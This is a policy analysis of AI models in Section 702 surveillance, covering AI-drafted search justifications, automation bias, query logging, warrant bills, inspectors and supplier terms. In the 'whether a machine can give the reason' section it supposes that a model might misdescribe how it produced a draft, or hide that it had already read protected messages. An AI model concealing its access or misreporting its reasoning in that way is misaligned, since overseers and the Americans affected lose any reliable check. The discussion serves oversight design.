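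Legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles for a human reviewer. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* picks out three for Section 702. An analyst could explain an algorithm's decision, take responsibility for it, or protect the dignity of the Americans it affects. According to the note, it is doubtful that anyone can do these jobs well when a model's decisions are so hard to predict, and the FISA Court didn't rely on any of them. The note interprets the court's approach as keeping a person involved mainly because a query needs a reason before it is run.

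### Whether a machine can give the reason

The note argues that this requirement rules out queries by current AI. A query needs a reason based on facts before anybody opens the database, and the models that predict best tend to be the hardest to explain in advance. Such a model might have to read protected messages before it could supply a reason for reading them. The note concludes that human analysts "must remain the sole drivers" of this surveillance.

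That is a good argument against a model that scores everyone in the database for risk, but a much weaker one against a language model that can read other files. The note also allows for a system that can give reasons without first opening a protected database.

Suppose an agency has a case file on the purchasing agent that contains no raw Section 702 information, only customs records, newspaper articles and the analyst's notes. A model reads the file and drafts a reason to search for the engineer's address. According to the draft, a March shipping record shows that the engineer's company sent valves to a firm the purchasing agent controls, and the engineer signs the company's export forms, so the search is likely to return messages about missile parts. The reason is specific and factual, and an analyst approves it before the search runs.

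So a machine can supply the words and the facts. The note's test is also stricter than ordinary practice, which lets an analyst who finds the engineer's address through one proper query use it to justify the next. Under that practice, the facts have to come before the query they support, but they can come from the same database.

The purpose of the search is probably the analyst's, because the analyst wanted to know who supplies the purchasing agent. If the model proposed the search unprompted and the analyst merely agreed, the analyst adopted a purpose the model suggested, which may be enough to make it the analyst's own.

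The factual basis depends on what the analyst did before approving:

- An analyst who opened the shipping record has a factual basis in the ordinary sense.
- An analyst who read only the draft is relying on someone else's account of the facts. People do this all the time, and FBI attorneys approve searches on the strength of facts that they didn't gather. But an attorney can ask a colleague how they know something, and a model's answer to that question may not describe how it actually produced the draft.
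- If the analyst clicked "approve" without reading, the facts may still be true, but no person had them in mind when the search ran. On a literal reading, the query fails the standard.

No public ruling decides the second or third case, and all three produce the same approved form. The example also depends on the model having no access to the raw messages. A model that had already read them could write a reason that cited only the case file, and the analyst couldn't tell that it had read the messages. The question may soon arise in practice, since the FBI's developers have explored using machine learning to help analysts write their reasons.

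### How often people catch a wrong answer

An approval adds little if the reviewer would have approved a bad draft too. Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine "automation bias" and first described it in aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads people to follow wrong advice or miss problems the machine didn't flag.

Experiments from before the current chatbots found that automated suggestions had large effects on people's judgments. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists got 82 percent right when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

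Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments. In the first, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give wrong answers to randomly chosen puzzles. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

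That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach on their own. A more useful comparison is with people who had no chatbot, who solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, so a faulty chatbot lowered the share solved by about 14 points, even counting the puzzles on which they never consulted it. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 percent to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

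In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but not clearly more likely to follow wrong advice. In the third, people still sometimes followed wrong advice even when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback.

These results transfer poorly to intelligence work. The participants were solving problems outside their own field and had no documents to check, whereas an analyst has a case file and colleagues, and has to put their name on the record. These differences could matter a good deal, because the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

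Doctors are a closer match because they judge incomplete evidence professionally. NEJM Clinician summarizes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases. About 70 percent chose to consult ChatGPT. Despite their training, the group whose suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors did significantly worse than the group with error-free suggestions.

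Warnings about a model's reliability can help people who review its advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). An agency could use a similar rating, but the rating models would need access to the same evidence as the analyst's model, and the light could still be green if they all missed the same email.

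Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. Its analysis could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. But the doctors had a patient in the room who could correct a mistake, whereas an analyst can't ask the engineer what an email meant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check, which suggests analysts may defer more than doctors do.

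*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to intelligence analysis, a small one with 29 German soldiers in an intelligence master's program. Each soldier had 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria and 30 minutes to answer a commander's questions and estimate how likely various claims were. Fourteen could use a language-model tool with semantic search and automatic summaries. They averaged 18.2 points on the questions, against 11.5 for those with ordinary keyword search. The tool helped most with short factual questions and made no significant difference on questions that needed a longer argument.

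Unlike the puzzle solvers, the soldiers with the tool were no more confident than those without it. That is mildly encouraging. The experiment shows that the tool was useful, but it didn't test whether the soldiers would have caught a mistake, because nobody planted errors in the tool's answers. One of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied professionals doing their own jobs. After the data company FactSet added AI to its platform in 2023, financial analysts who adopted it used 40 percent more sources and covered a broader range of topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59 percent. The researchers think the analysts struggled to combine so much information, especially when already overloaded. Intelligence analysts could easily have the same trouble. They also get less feedback. A company's results eventually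 show whether a financial forecast was right, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether the engineer was a supplier.

None of these studies involved approving a written reason for searching private messages. They suggest that analysts would approve some bad reasons, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

### Ten thousand reasons a day

The workload could weaken the check further. If models write 10,000 justifications a day and a person spends two minutes on each, the reviews would take about 333 hours. The agency would need 42 people working eight-hour days with no breaks or other duties. A team of six would have about 17 seconds for each justification.

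This is far above the present volume of searches about Americans, for which the FBI used 7,413 U.S.-person terms in all of 2025. But every query needs a factual basis, not only those about Americans, and models could run many more searches than people do. In the earlier example of 1,000 analysts, models ran 40 million searches a year, or 160,000 each working day. An agency would reach 10,000 justifications a day if it asked for a written reason for one search in sixteen.

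Two minutes is enough to read a paragraph, but perhaps not to find and read the shipping record behind it. At ten minutes each, reviewing the same 10,000 justifications would take about 208 working days. If 1 percent of them were wrong and the reviewers caught half, 50 improper searches a day would go ahead with a person's approval on record.

Decisions about keeping data raise the same problem. A senior official can exempt information about Americans from the usual five-year deletion limit by signing a written justification that it meets an approved intelligence need. Just Security warns that a model could write those justifications faster than any human workforce, and that the official's signature might then mean little. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially valuable, hoping a model would later find a connection in them. Agencies would then delete much less under the five-year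 limit.

This is a prediction, and no public document shows an agency using a language model in this way. The FBI's automatic alerts are a modest precedent, because its deletion software could count their markings as a person's review. Weak reasons for keeping the engineer's messages may also do more lasting harm than weak reasons for a query. An improper query exposes the messages to one analyst, whereas improperly keeping them leaves them available to searches for years.

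### The sourcing standards for finished reports

Finished intelligence reports have much more detailed rules on checking. Two Intelligence Community Directives from January 2015, both still listed by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what a reader should be able to verify.

ODNI's *ICD 203* covers analysis in general, including how analysts describe their sources' credibility, express uncertainty and separate information from inference. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) covers citations. A report needs an endnote whenever it cites a source directly or bases a judgment, estimate or confidence level on one. The endnote must identify the source clearly enough for a reader to find it.

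A system that retrieves messages and cites them in its answer could meet some of these requirements easily and others only with an analyst's help:

| Requirement | What cited retrieval can do |
|---|---|
| An identifier that leads to the source | Software can attach one to every message automatically |
| The most original source | The model can cite the email itself, if it doesn't cite a machine-written summary instead |
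| A citation wherever a judgment depends on a source | The model can add one, but the cited email may not be what led to the judgment |
| A description of the source's credibility, such as its motives or possible deception | The model can repeat what somebody has recorded; otherwise an analyst has to assess the source |
| A clear line between information and inference | The model can attempt it, but an analyst has to check |

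Suppose a model writes, "The engineer supplies rocket components," and cites the email in which the purchasing agent asks whether the engineer can ship some. The citation leads to the original email, but anyone who opens it will find only the agent's question, with no answer from the engineer. Citations work well here because the check takes seconds. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI when checking its output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

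Citations help less with omissions. If the engineer wrote back to refuse and the model never retrieved that reply, every endnote could be correct and the report would still mislead. The analyst would have to search again to discover the omission. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to the same paper, but an analyst who decided first on every question would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

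The chatbot itself may also count as a source under ICD 206. The directive's definition includes anything that "contributes to" or "affects" the basis for analysis, and agencies must keep a record of certain sources, such as "a chat session transcript", for at least a year. The drafters were presumably thinking of chats between people. Federal News Network reports that a newer standard explicitly covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI services. But according to MeriTalk, ODNI wrote that standard for open-source and commercially available information, so it doesn't settle how to cite a model that has read intercepted email.

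The larger gap is that ICD 206 applies only to designated types of finished report. A model's list of leads, its summary for an analyst's own use, or its draft reason for a search doesn't need endnotes. An unsourced sentence could therefore lead to a search for the engineer's address without breaking the directive.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the drafted reason is wrong because the company that shipped the valves is a different firm with the same name as the engineer's employer. Page 31 of the case file shows this, but a developer had set the model to read only the first 20 pages of any file. The analyst approves the draft, an attorney approves the search, and the analyst reads the engineer's private messages. A supervisor later forwards a report based on them.

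| Person or company | What they saw | What they didn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The question, the draft and the search results | Page 31 |
| Attorney | The approval form | The case file |
| Supervisor | The finished report | How the search began |
| Developer | The 20-page setting | This case |
| Vendor | The model and its training data | The case file and the settings |

Formally, the analyst answers for the search. The query record names the analyst, and an auditor who discovered the mix-up would probably count it as a query that failed the standard. A sensible argument for this is that the analyst could have opened the file, and that people would have less reason to read what they approve if they could blame the software. But this assumes that the analyst had enough time and could see which pages the model had skipped.

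Agencies also have officials with general responsibility for AI. ODNI's *ICD 505*, signed in January 2025, requires the head of each intelligence agency to name a chief AI officer, and the U.S. Code contains a similar requirement. Naming an officer doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular bad search. On bias in analysis, the directive refers readers to ICD 203, which sets standards for analysts' work. In March 2026, ODNI was also developing a policy framework to speed up AI adoption (Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026)).

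The vendor is the hardest to hold responsible. Just Security notes that AI companies generally treat their training data as proprietary and may refuse to share it even with the government. If the model had read page 31 and still confused the two companies, the agency might never find out why. The vendor might not be able to investigate either, because it couldn't see the classified file.

In this example the cause is easy to fix once somebody looks for it. But if the agency records the search as the analyst's error, it will probably send the analyst for more training, and the model will keep reading only the first 20 pages of everyone else's files.

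## Proposals for stronger control of automated queries

Reformers have proposed controls other than more training for analysts, which wouldn't change a setting that hides most of a file from the model. They are a court order before anyone reads the results, inspectors with access to the agency's systems, disclosure and testing of the software, and conditions in suppliers' contracts. Two cases help to compare these controls. In one, the FBI's participants filter runs queries that nobody records. In the other, a model finds the engineer in Ohio from a description, without anyone entering a name or address.

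### Three warrant bills

Three Senate bills from 2026 would generally stop officials from reading an American's stored messages without a court order. Senator Mike Lee and three colleagues introduced the first, the *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (SAFE Act), in February. Ron Wyden introduced the broadest, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, on March 12 with Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis. On June 10, two days before Section 702 lapsed, Wyden introduced a shorter bill, *To implement reforms relating to foreign intelligence surveillance authorities*, which would have extended the law by nine months.

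None of the three has passed, and all will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Baratta reports that the midterm elections considerably improved the outlook for privacy reforms, so their ideas may do better in the next Congress.

The bills protect "covered persons", meaning U.S. persons and anyone else located in the United States. They restrict opening the results rather than running the search. Senator Lee's office explains in its summary, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, that officials could still search for an American and read the metadata without a warrant. An analyst could enter the engineer's address and see that the engineer and the purchasing agent had exchanged 14 messages, and when, but would need an order to open any of them.

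| | SAFE Act | Government Surveillance Reform Act | Wyden's June bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a query | Any manual or automated technique for detecting or retrieving information | Any manual or automated use of terms to retrieve information | Same as the SAFE Act |
| What triggers the warrant rule | A term associated with a covered person, any purpose of finding information about one, or a specific reason to expect it | A term associated with a covered person, or a significant purpose of retrieving information about one | A term associated with a covered person, or a significant purpose of detecting or retrieving information about one |
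| Emergencies | An emergency authorization, followed by an application to the FISA Court | An official's reasonable belief that a threat to life is imminent, with a report within 14 days | The same belief, with a report within 7 days and a ruling by the court |
| Responsibility for automated queries | No special rule | The official who was the "proximate cause" | The official who was the "proximate cause" |

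All three bills also have exceptions for consent and for defense against cyberattacks. The SAFE Act's cyber exception is the narrowest, covering only searches for possible victims and for people whose computers an attacker is using without their knowledge.

The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require agencies to record every query, including those about foreigners, with a statement of the facts that justify it. If an analyst wrongly marked an American's address as foreign, the FBI could then check the written justification. The Act would also apply its warrant rule to communications collected under Executive Order 12333. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers that, under this rule, officials could still search the data of users outside the United States without a warrant.

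Any of the bills would settle the legal question about the FBI's filter. The Government Surveillance Reform Act's definition of a query includes retrieval from "a subset" of the data, even one that an earlier query created. Clicking on the engineer's name would therefore be a new query, and the analyst could not open the 14 messages that way without an order. The analyst could still read the same 14 by scrolling through all 400 of the purchasing agent's messages. This difference follows from the rule's purpose, which is to limit the singling out of one American.

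A clearer definition wouldn't have revealed the filter, though, because nobody at the FBI thought of it as a search. Finding such a filter still requires someone to examine how the software works.

### Whether a warrant rule reaches semantic search

A warrant rule that depended only on U.S.-person terms would have the same gap as today's query records, and would miss open questions that lead to an American. The purpose trigger in each bill is meant to go further. Here is how two of the bills would probably apply to the running example:

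| Search | Government Surveillance Reform Act | SAFE Act |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's email address | Covered, because of the term | Covered, because of the term |
| "A relative in Ohio who handles the export paperwork" | Covered, because of the purpose and perhaps the term | Covered, for the same reasons |
| "Americans who could supply rocket components" | Covered, because of the purpose | Covered, because of the purpose |
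| "Who supplies the purchasing agent?" | Probably not covered | Covered only if there is a specific reason to expect an American in the results |

The last search is the hardest to classify, because a sincere question about a foreigner can lead a model to an American. Suppose an agency knows that 30 of its last 100 questions about suppliers turned up someone in the United States. That is a reason to expect an American, but it may not be the "specific reason" the SAFE Act requires, because it is based on past questions and not on anything about this purchasing agent. Once the model's third search returns an address in Ohio, the reason is specific, but a fourth search for that address would be covered anyway.

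Suppose an analyst asks about a foreigner's suppliers, and a model searches for the foreigner's relative in Ohio. The Government Surveillance Reform Act attributes an automated query to the official who caused it, so the analyst would be responsible for the search. But the Act doesn't specify whether to judge the purpose by the analyst's question or by the search the model wrote. An agency that looked only at the question could conclude that the search had no significant purpose concerning an American. Congress could close this gap by applying the purpose test to each search the model generates.

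The same Act keeps the word "terms", so it is arguable whether it covers a search that starts from an embedding instead of words. The SAFE Act and Wyden's June bill avoid this problem by covering "any technique", but their definition may be too broad. A program that labels messages "missile components" arguably detects information, so labeling could count as a query even though the FISA Court has treated it as processing. The June bill requires every query to be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and a program that labels every message could hardly meet that test for each one. The bill also requires the query record to list "each term used", and a labeling program may use none. The bill does exempt oversight and training activities from its purpose rule.

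Neither definition settles whether a model may read messages that an analyst may not. The bills forbid an "officer or employee" to access the protected results, and a model is neither. However, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the June bill both require agencies to attribute automated "accesses" to an official. This suggests that a model's reading counts as the official's own, so an analyst couldn't avoid the warrant rule by asking a model for a summary. Treating it that way would depart sharply from the observability argument, which holds that a machine's reading raises no privacy issue until something leaves the machine.

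Semantic search also makes the warrant-free step more revealing. When an analyst searches for the engineer's address, the metadata shows only that the engineer wrote to a target. If the analyst searches for messages about rocket components and the engineer's name comes up, the analyst learns something about what the engineer wrote without opening a message. After ten such searches on different subjects, the analyst could know a good deal about the contents from names and dates alone. The bills' distinction between content and metadata works much better for searches by address than for searches by meaning.

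The main way to satisfy the warrant rule is to get an order that names its subject, but a search for unknown people has no subject to name yet. The analyst would have to run the search, pick out the engineer from the metadata, and then apply for an order. This is workable for one engineer, but if the search returned 200 Americans, the agency would have to choose whom to investigate from very little information, or let the model read the protected messages and choose.

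### Early searches, speed and intelligence value

The main objection to requiring a warrant is that searches are most useful before an agent has enough evidence to get one. Klein gives the example of a person who seems to be moving toward violence and has been in touch with an Islamic State member abroad. The only sign of that connection may be in the database. Klein thinks a court-order rule could rebuild the "wall" that kept intelligence from criminal investigators before September 11.

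Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that supports the Government Surveillance Reform Act, answers this in *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). The bill requires a warrant only for reading contents, so an agent could still check whether a person appears in the database. In Klein's example, the agent would discover the contact with the Islamic State member.

The agent might still be unable to proceed at that point. Goitein explains that an order under FISA's traditional rules requires probable cause that an American is an agent of a foreign power, which means possible involvement in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism. A recruit and a worried cousin could have identical metadata, so ARI's answer works for finding a connection but less well for judging what it means.

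Klein's example supports ARI's position better than Klein's. Before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, investigators knew that the gunman had written to the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki but failed to check whether al-Awlaki had replied, which they could have learned from metadata.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff describe a stronger case from 2023, in which the FBI stopped a possibly imminent attack by a U.S. person who had picked out infrastructure sites. The FBI had first identified the suspect and searched Section 702 data less than a month earlier. Later searches helped agents follow the plot as it developed and the suspect changed messaging platforms. An order or the emergency exception might have covered those later searches. The public account is too short to tell whether agents could have justified opening the first results.

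Supporters of the program also cite its overall value. NSA reporting from Section 702 appeared in 63 percent of articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025, according to the same staff report. That figure measures the use of what the program collects, mostly about foreigners, rather than what officials learn by searching for Americans. ARI quotes the Board's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown those searches to have "nearly as significant value" as the program overall. The 2026 staff report calls the searches vital and gives examples, including some that helped to secure the release of several hostages. Hostages can rarely consent to a search, but the bills would let someone with legal authority consent for a person who cannot.

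The delay would depend on how many results officials wanted to read. The FBI used 7,413 U.S.-person terms in 2025. If a fifth of those terms returned messages that an agent needed to open, and each term required its own application, the FBI would have to file almost 1,500 applications a year, or about six every working day. Nobody outside the government can say whether a fifth is realistic, but the SAFE Act would require an annual count of how often officials opened protected results. Language models could raise the number a lot, since they run searches that an analyst wouldn't have time for.

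Klein also argues on constitutional grounds that the government created and owns the database, that an analyst could lawfully have read each message when it arrived, and that it would be odd if a person regained privacy in an email that an officer had already read. This argument is most persuasive for messages that someone did read, but most of the value of a language model comes from messages that no analyst would have had time to open.

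### Inspectors with access to the systems

Justice Department lawyers discovered the FBI's filter while watching employees use a system that the lawyers couldn't log in to. Inspectors with their own access might have found the filter years earlier. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada each divide the work of approving and inspecting surveillance differently.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires an independent judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant for bulk interception. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff then inspect the agencies, which must give them access to computer systems on request. Analysts generally need a further warrant to select messages using criteria that refer to a person known to be in the British Islands, if the aim is to find that person's messages. The word "criteria" is broader than "terms" and could include a description, but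 the rule concerns a known individual, so it would probably not cover an open-ended question. A commissioner can refuse to approve a warrant, but the power to quash one or order an agency to destroy data lies mainly with a separate court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

Even with access, inspectors could easily miss a filter, since they have missed a much larger failure. For years MI5, the domestic security service, kept intercepted data in a computer environment with poor controls on copying and deletion. The commissioner learned of the problem only when MI5 reported it in 2019, and the tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully.

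Dutch law comes closest to covering a model that finds people without using their names. Under the 2017 intelligence act, the agencies need permission for automated analysis of bulk-intercepted metadata when it aims to identify people or organizations. This requirement depends on the purpose of the analysis, so it applies even if nobody typed a name. The act also forbids the agencies to take measures against a person based solely on the results of an automated analysis. One body, the TIB, reviews permissions in advance, and its decisions are binding. Another, the CTIVD, inspects the agencies and has direct access to their systems.

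The CTIVD can also make binding decisions in some cases. In 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the two Dutch intelligence agencies to destroy five bulk datasets. Under a temporary law that took effect in July 2024, it can also halt ongoing operations in investigations into countries with offensive cyber programs and have the data destroyed. The government can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. An inspector with a similar power who found a hidden query function could switch it off the same day, without waiting for the agency or a court to act.

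Canada separates approval from review more strictly. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve certain ministerial authorizations before the signals intelligence agency can use them. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines activities afterwards and has a right to almost all information except Cabinet secrets. Its recommendations aren't binding, so it could describe a hidden query function in detail but would have to persuade the signals agency to remove it. Its early annual reports also described difficulty in getting independent access to the signals agency's records.

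Inspectors could also monitor searches as they happen. Congress asked for a study of near-real-time monitoring at the FBI, and the government concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to introduce it within a year, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff. Even with enough resources, monitoring the query log would have revealed no more about the filter than the audits did. The system would have to track retrievals from the database itself and flag any without a matching log entry.

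### Disclosing and testing the tools

The bills would produce more figures but little information about software. Under the SAFE Act, the Attorney General would report to Congress each year, by agency, the number of covered queries, the times officials opened protected results, the exceptions they used, and the times they ran two or more approved queries together. The last count might capture some agentic searches. An FBI attorney would also have to approve any two or more queries that the bureau ran together, including through "any successor tool". A model that turns one question into eight searches seems to fit that description, so the rule could require an attorney's approval for nearly every question an FBI employee asked such a tool.

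A fuller disclosure rule would require agencies to report which models can reach raw information, what each model does with it, and when an update changes how a model works. Agencies could include this in their yearly submission to the FISA Court. They have a fair reason to keep some details from the public, since a foreign target who knew the model might learn to word messages so that it misses them. That reason doesn't apply to judges or to members of Congress with clearances.

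A list of models would include the semantic search tool but not the filter. To find functions like that, agencies would have to test every route to the data, whether or not it involves AI. They could test each of the main protections separately:

- **Search rules:** Testers plant invented messages, retrieve them through every function of the system, and check that each retrieval appears in the log with the right label. Some of the searches should describe an invented American without a name.
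- **Masking:** Testers give the model reports in which "a U.S. person" replaces a name they know, and count how often the model works out who it is.
- **Deletion:** Testers delete a planted message and then look for what remains, including its embedding, any summary of it, and any stored answer that relied on it.

If a system fails to log 1 percent of searches at random, the chance that 300 test searches reveal no failure is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Finding no failures in 300 tests is therefore decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but at 40 million searches a year, a rate just under that could still mean almost 400,000 unlogged searches. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, which software can run overnight.

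The figures also hold only if failures are spread evenly. The filter failed every time anyone used it and the ordinary search box didn't, so testing each function ten times would have revealed more than testing the search box 30,000 times. Agencies would need to repeat the tests after each update, because a new model might identify people whom the old one couldn't.

### Executive rules after June 2026

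Presidents can impose such duties without Congress, and the Biden administration had begun to do so. Its 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, came with a framework for agencies. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the framework prohibited some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of "high-impact" uses, and set minimum risk-management practices. It also required an annual inventory of high-impact uses, which is close to the disclosure described above.

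On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. It went to the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the CIA and FBI as well as to the military. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and a burden on AI adoption, and promises an annual review of key guidance.

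According to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*, the new memorandum requires any use of AI to respect the Constitution and privacy laws, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for this. EPIC objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to comply and has no equivalent of the old framework. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Warren has called for hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed.

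The change may matter less than it appears for searches of Section 702 data, because the statute and the court-approved procedures still apply. But those rules depend on the definition of a query. A general duty to assess and test high-impact AI could have covered automated work that doesn't meet that definition, such as scoring everyone who writes to the purchasing agent. An instruction to obey the law adds nothing in those cases, because no law clearly requires anyone to give a reason or keep a record.

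### What suppliers can forbid and what they can see

AI companies can set their own conditions. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over this refusal, which, according to NTD, barred the company from doing business with the government and its contractors. The dispute was still going on when the new memorandum came out in June.

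OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as that dispute came to a head. After public criticism, the company announced added terms in early March that bar the department from intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, couldn't use the service without a further change to the contract.

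Terms like these may not protect the engineer in Ohio. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad, and an agency would probably describe a search of its data as foreign intelligence, not domestic surveillance. Anthropic continued to support foreign intelligence work. The word "intentionally" is another problem, because an analyst who asks about a foreign purchasing agent doesn't intend the model to search for an American. No AI supplier's terms could have applied to the FBI's filter, which had no AI model in it.

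A supplier also can't enforce a rule that it has no way of checking. What it can see on a classified network depends on how the agency has installed the model:

| | Model on the agency's own isolated computers | Model in a classified cloud with the supplier's cleared staff |
|---|---|---|
| Which version the agency received | Yes | Yes |
| How much the agency uses the model | Only if the agency reports it | Usually |
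| Prompts and answers | No | Only if the contract allows it |
| Whether a retrieved message came from Section 702 | No | Only if the agency labels it and the staff may see the label |
| What officials did with the answer | No | No |

Even a supplier that discovered misuse might be unable to act. According to the White House fact sheet on the June memorandum, agencies must stop companies from switching off, weakening or changing AI that "American warfighters depend on" unless the companies have permission first. The government is understandably worried that a supplier could switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and supports military operations, so the clause could well cover its search tools, though the wording leaves this open. If it does, a supplier would need the agency's permission to switch off or restrict a tool that the agency was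 using in breach of contract.

Suppliers have more influence before delivery. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations collection *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that what governments require and buy over the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale, and on whose terms. An agency could make query logging a condition of purchase, and a supplier could build a search tool that won't run without it. The supplier could also train the model to refuse certain requests. But a model that receives only the request "find the relative who handles the export paperwork" can't reliably determine whether the relative is an American, whether a judge has signed an order, or whether the messages it is about to read came from Section 702.
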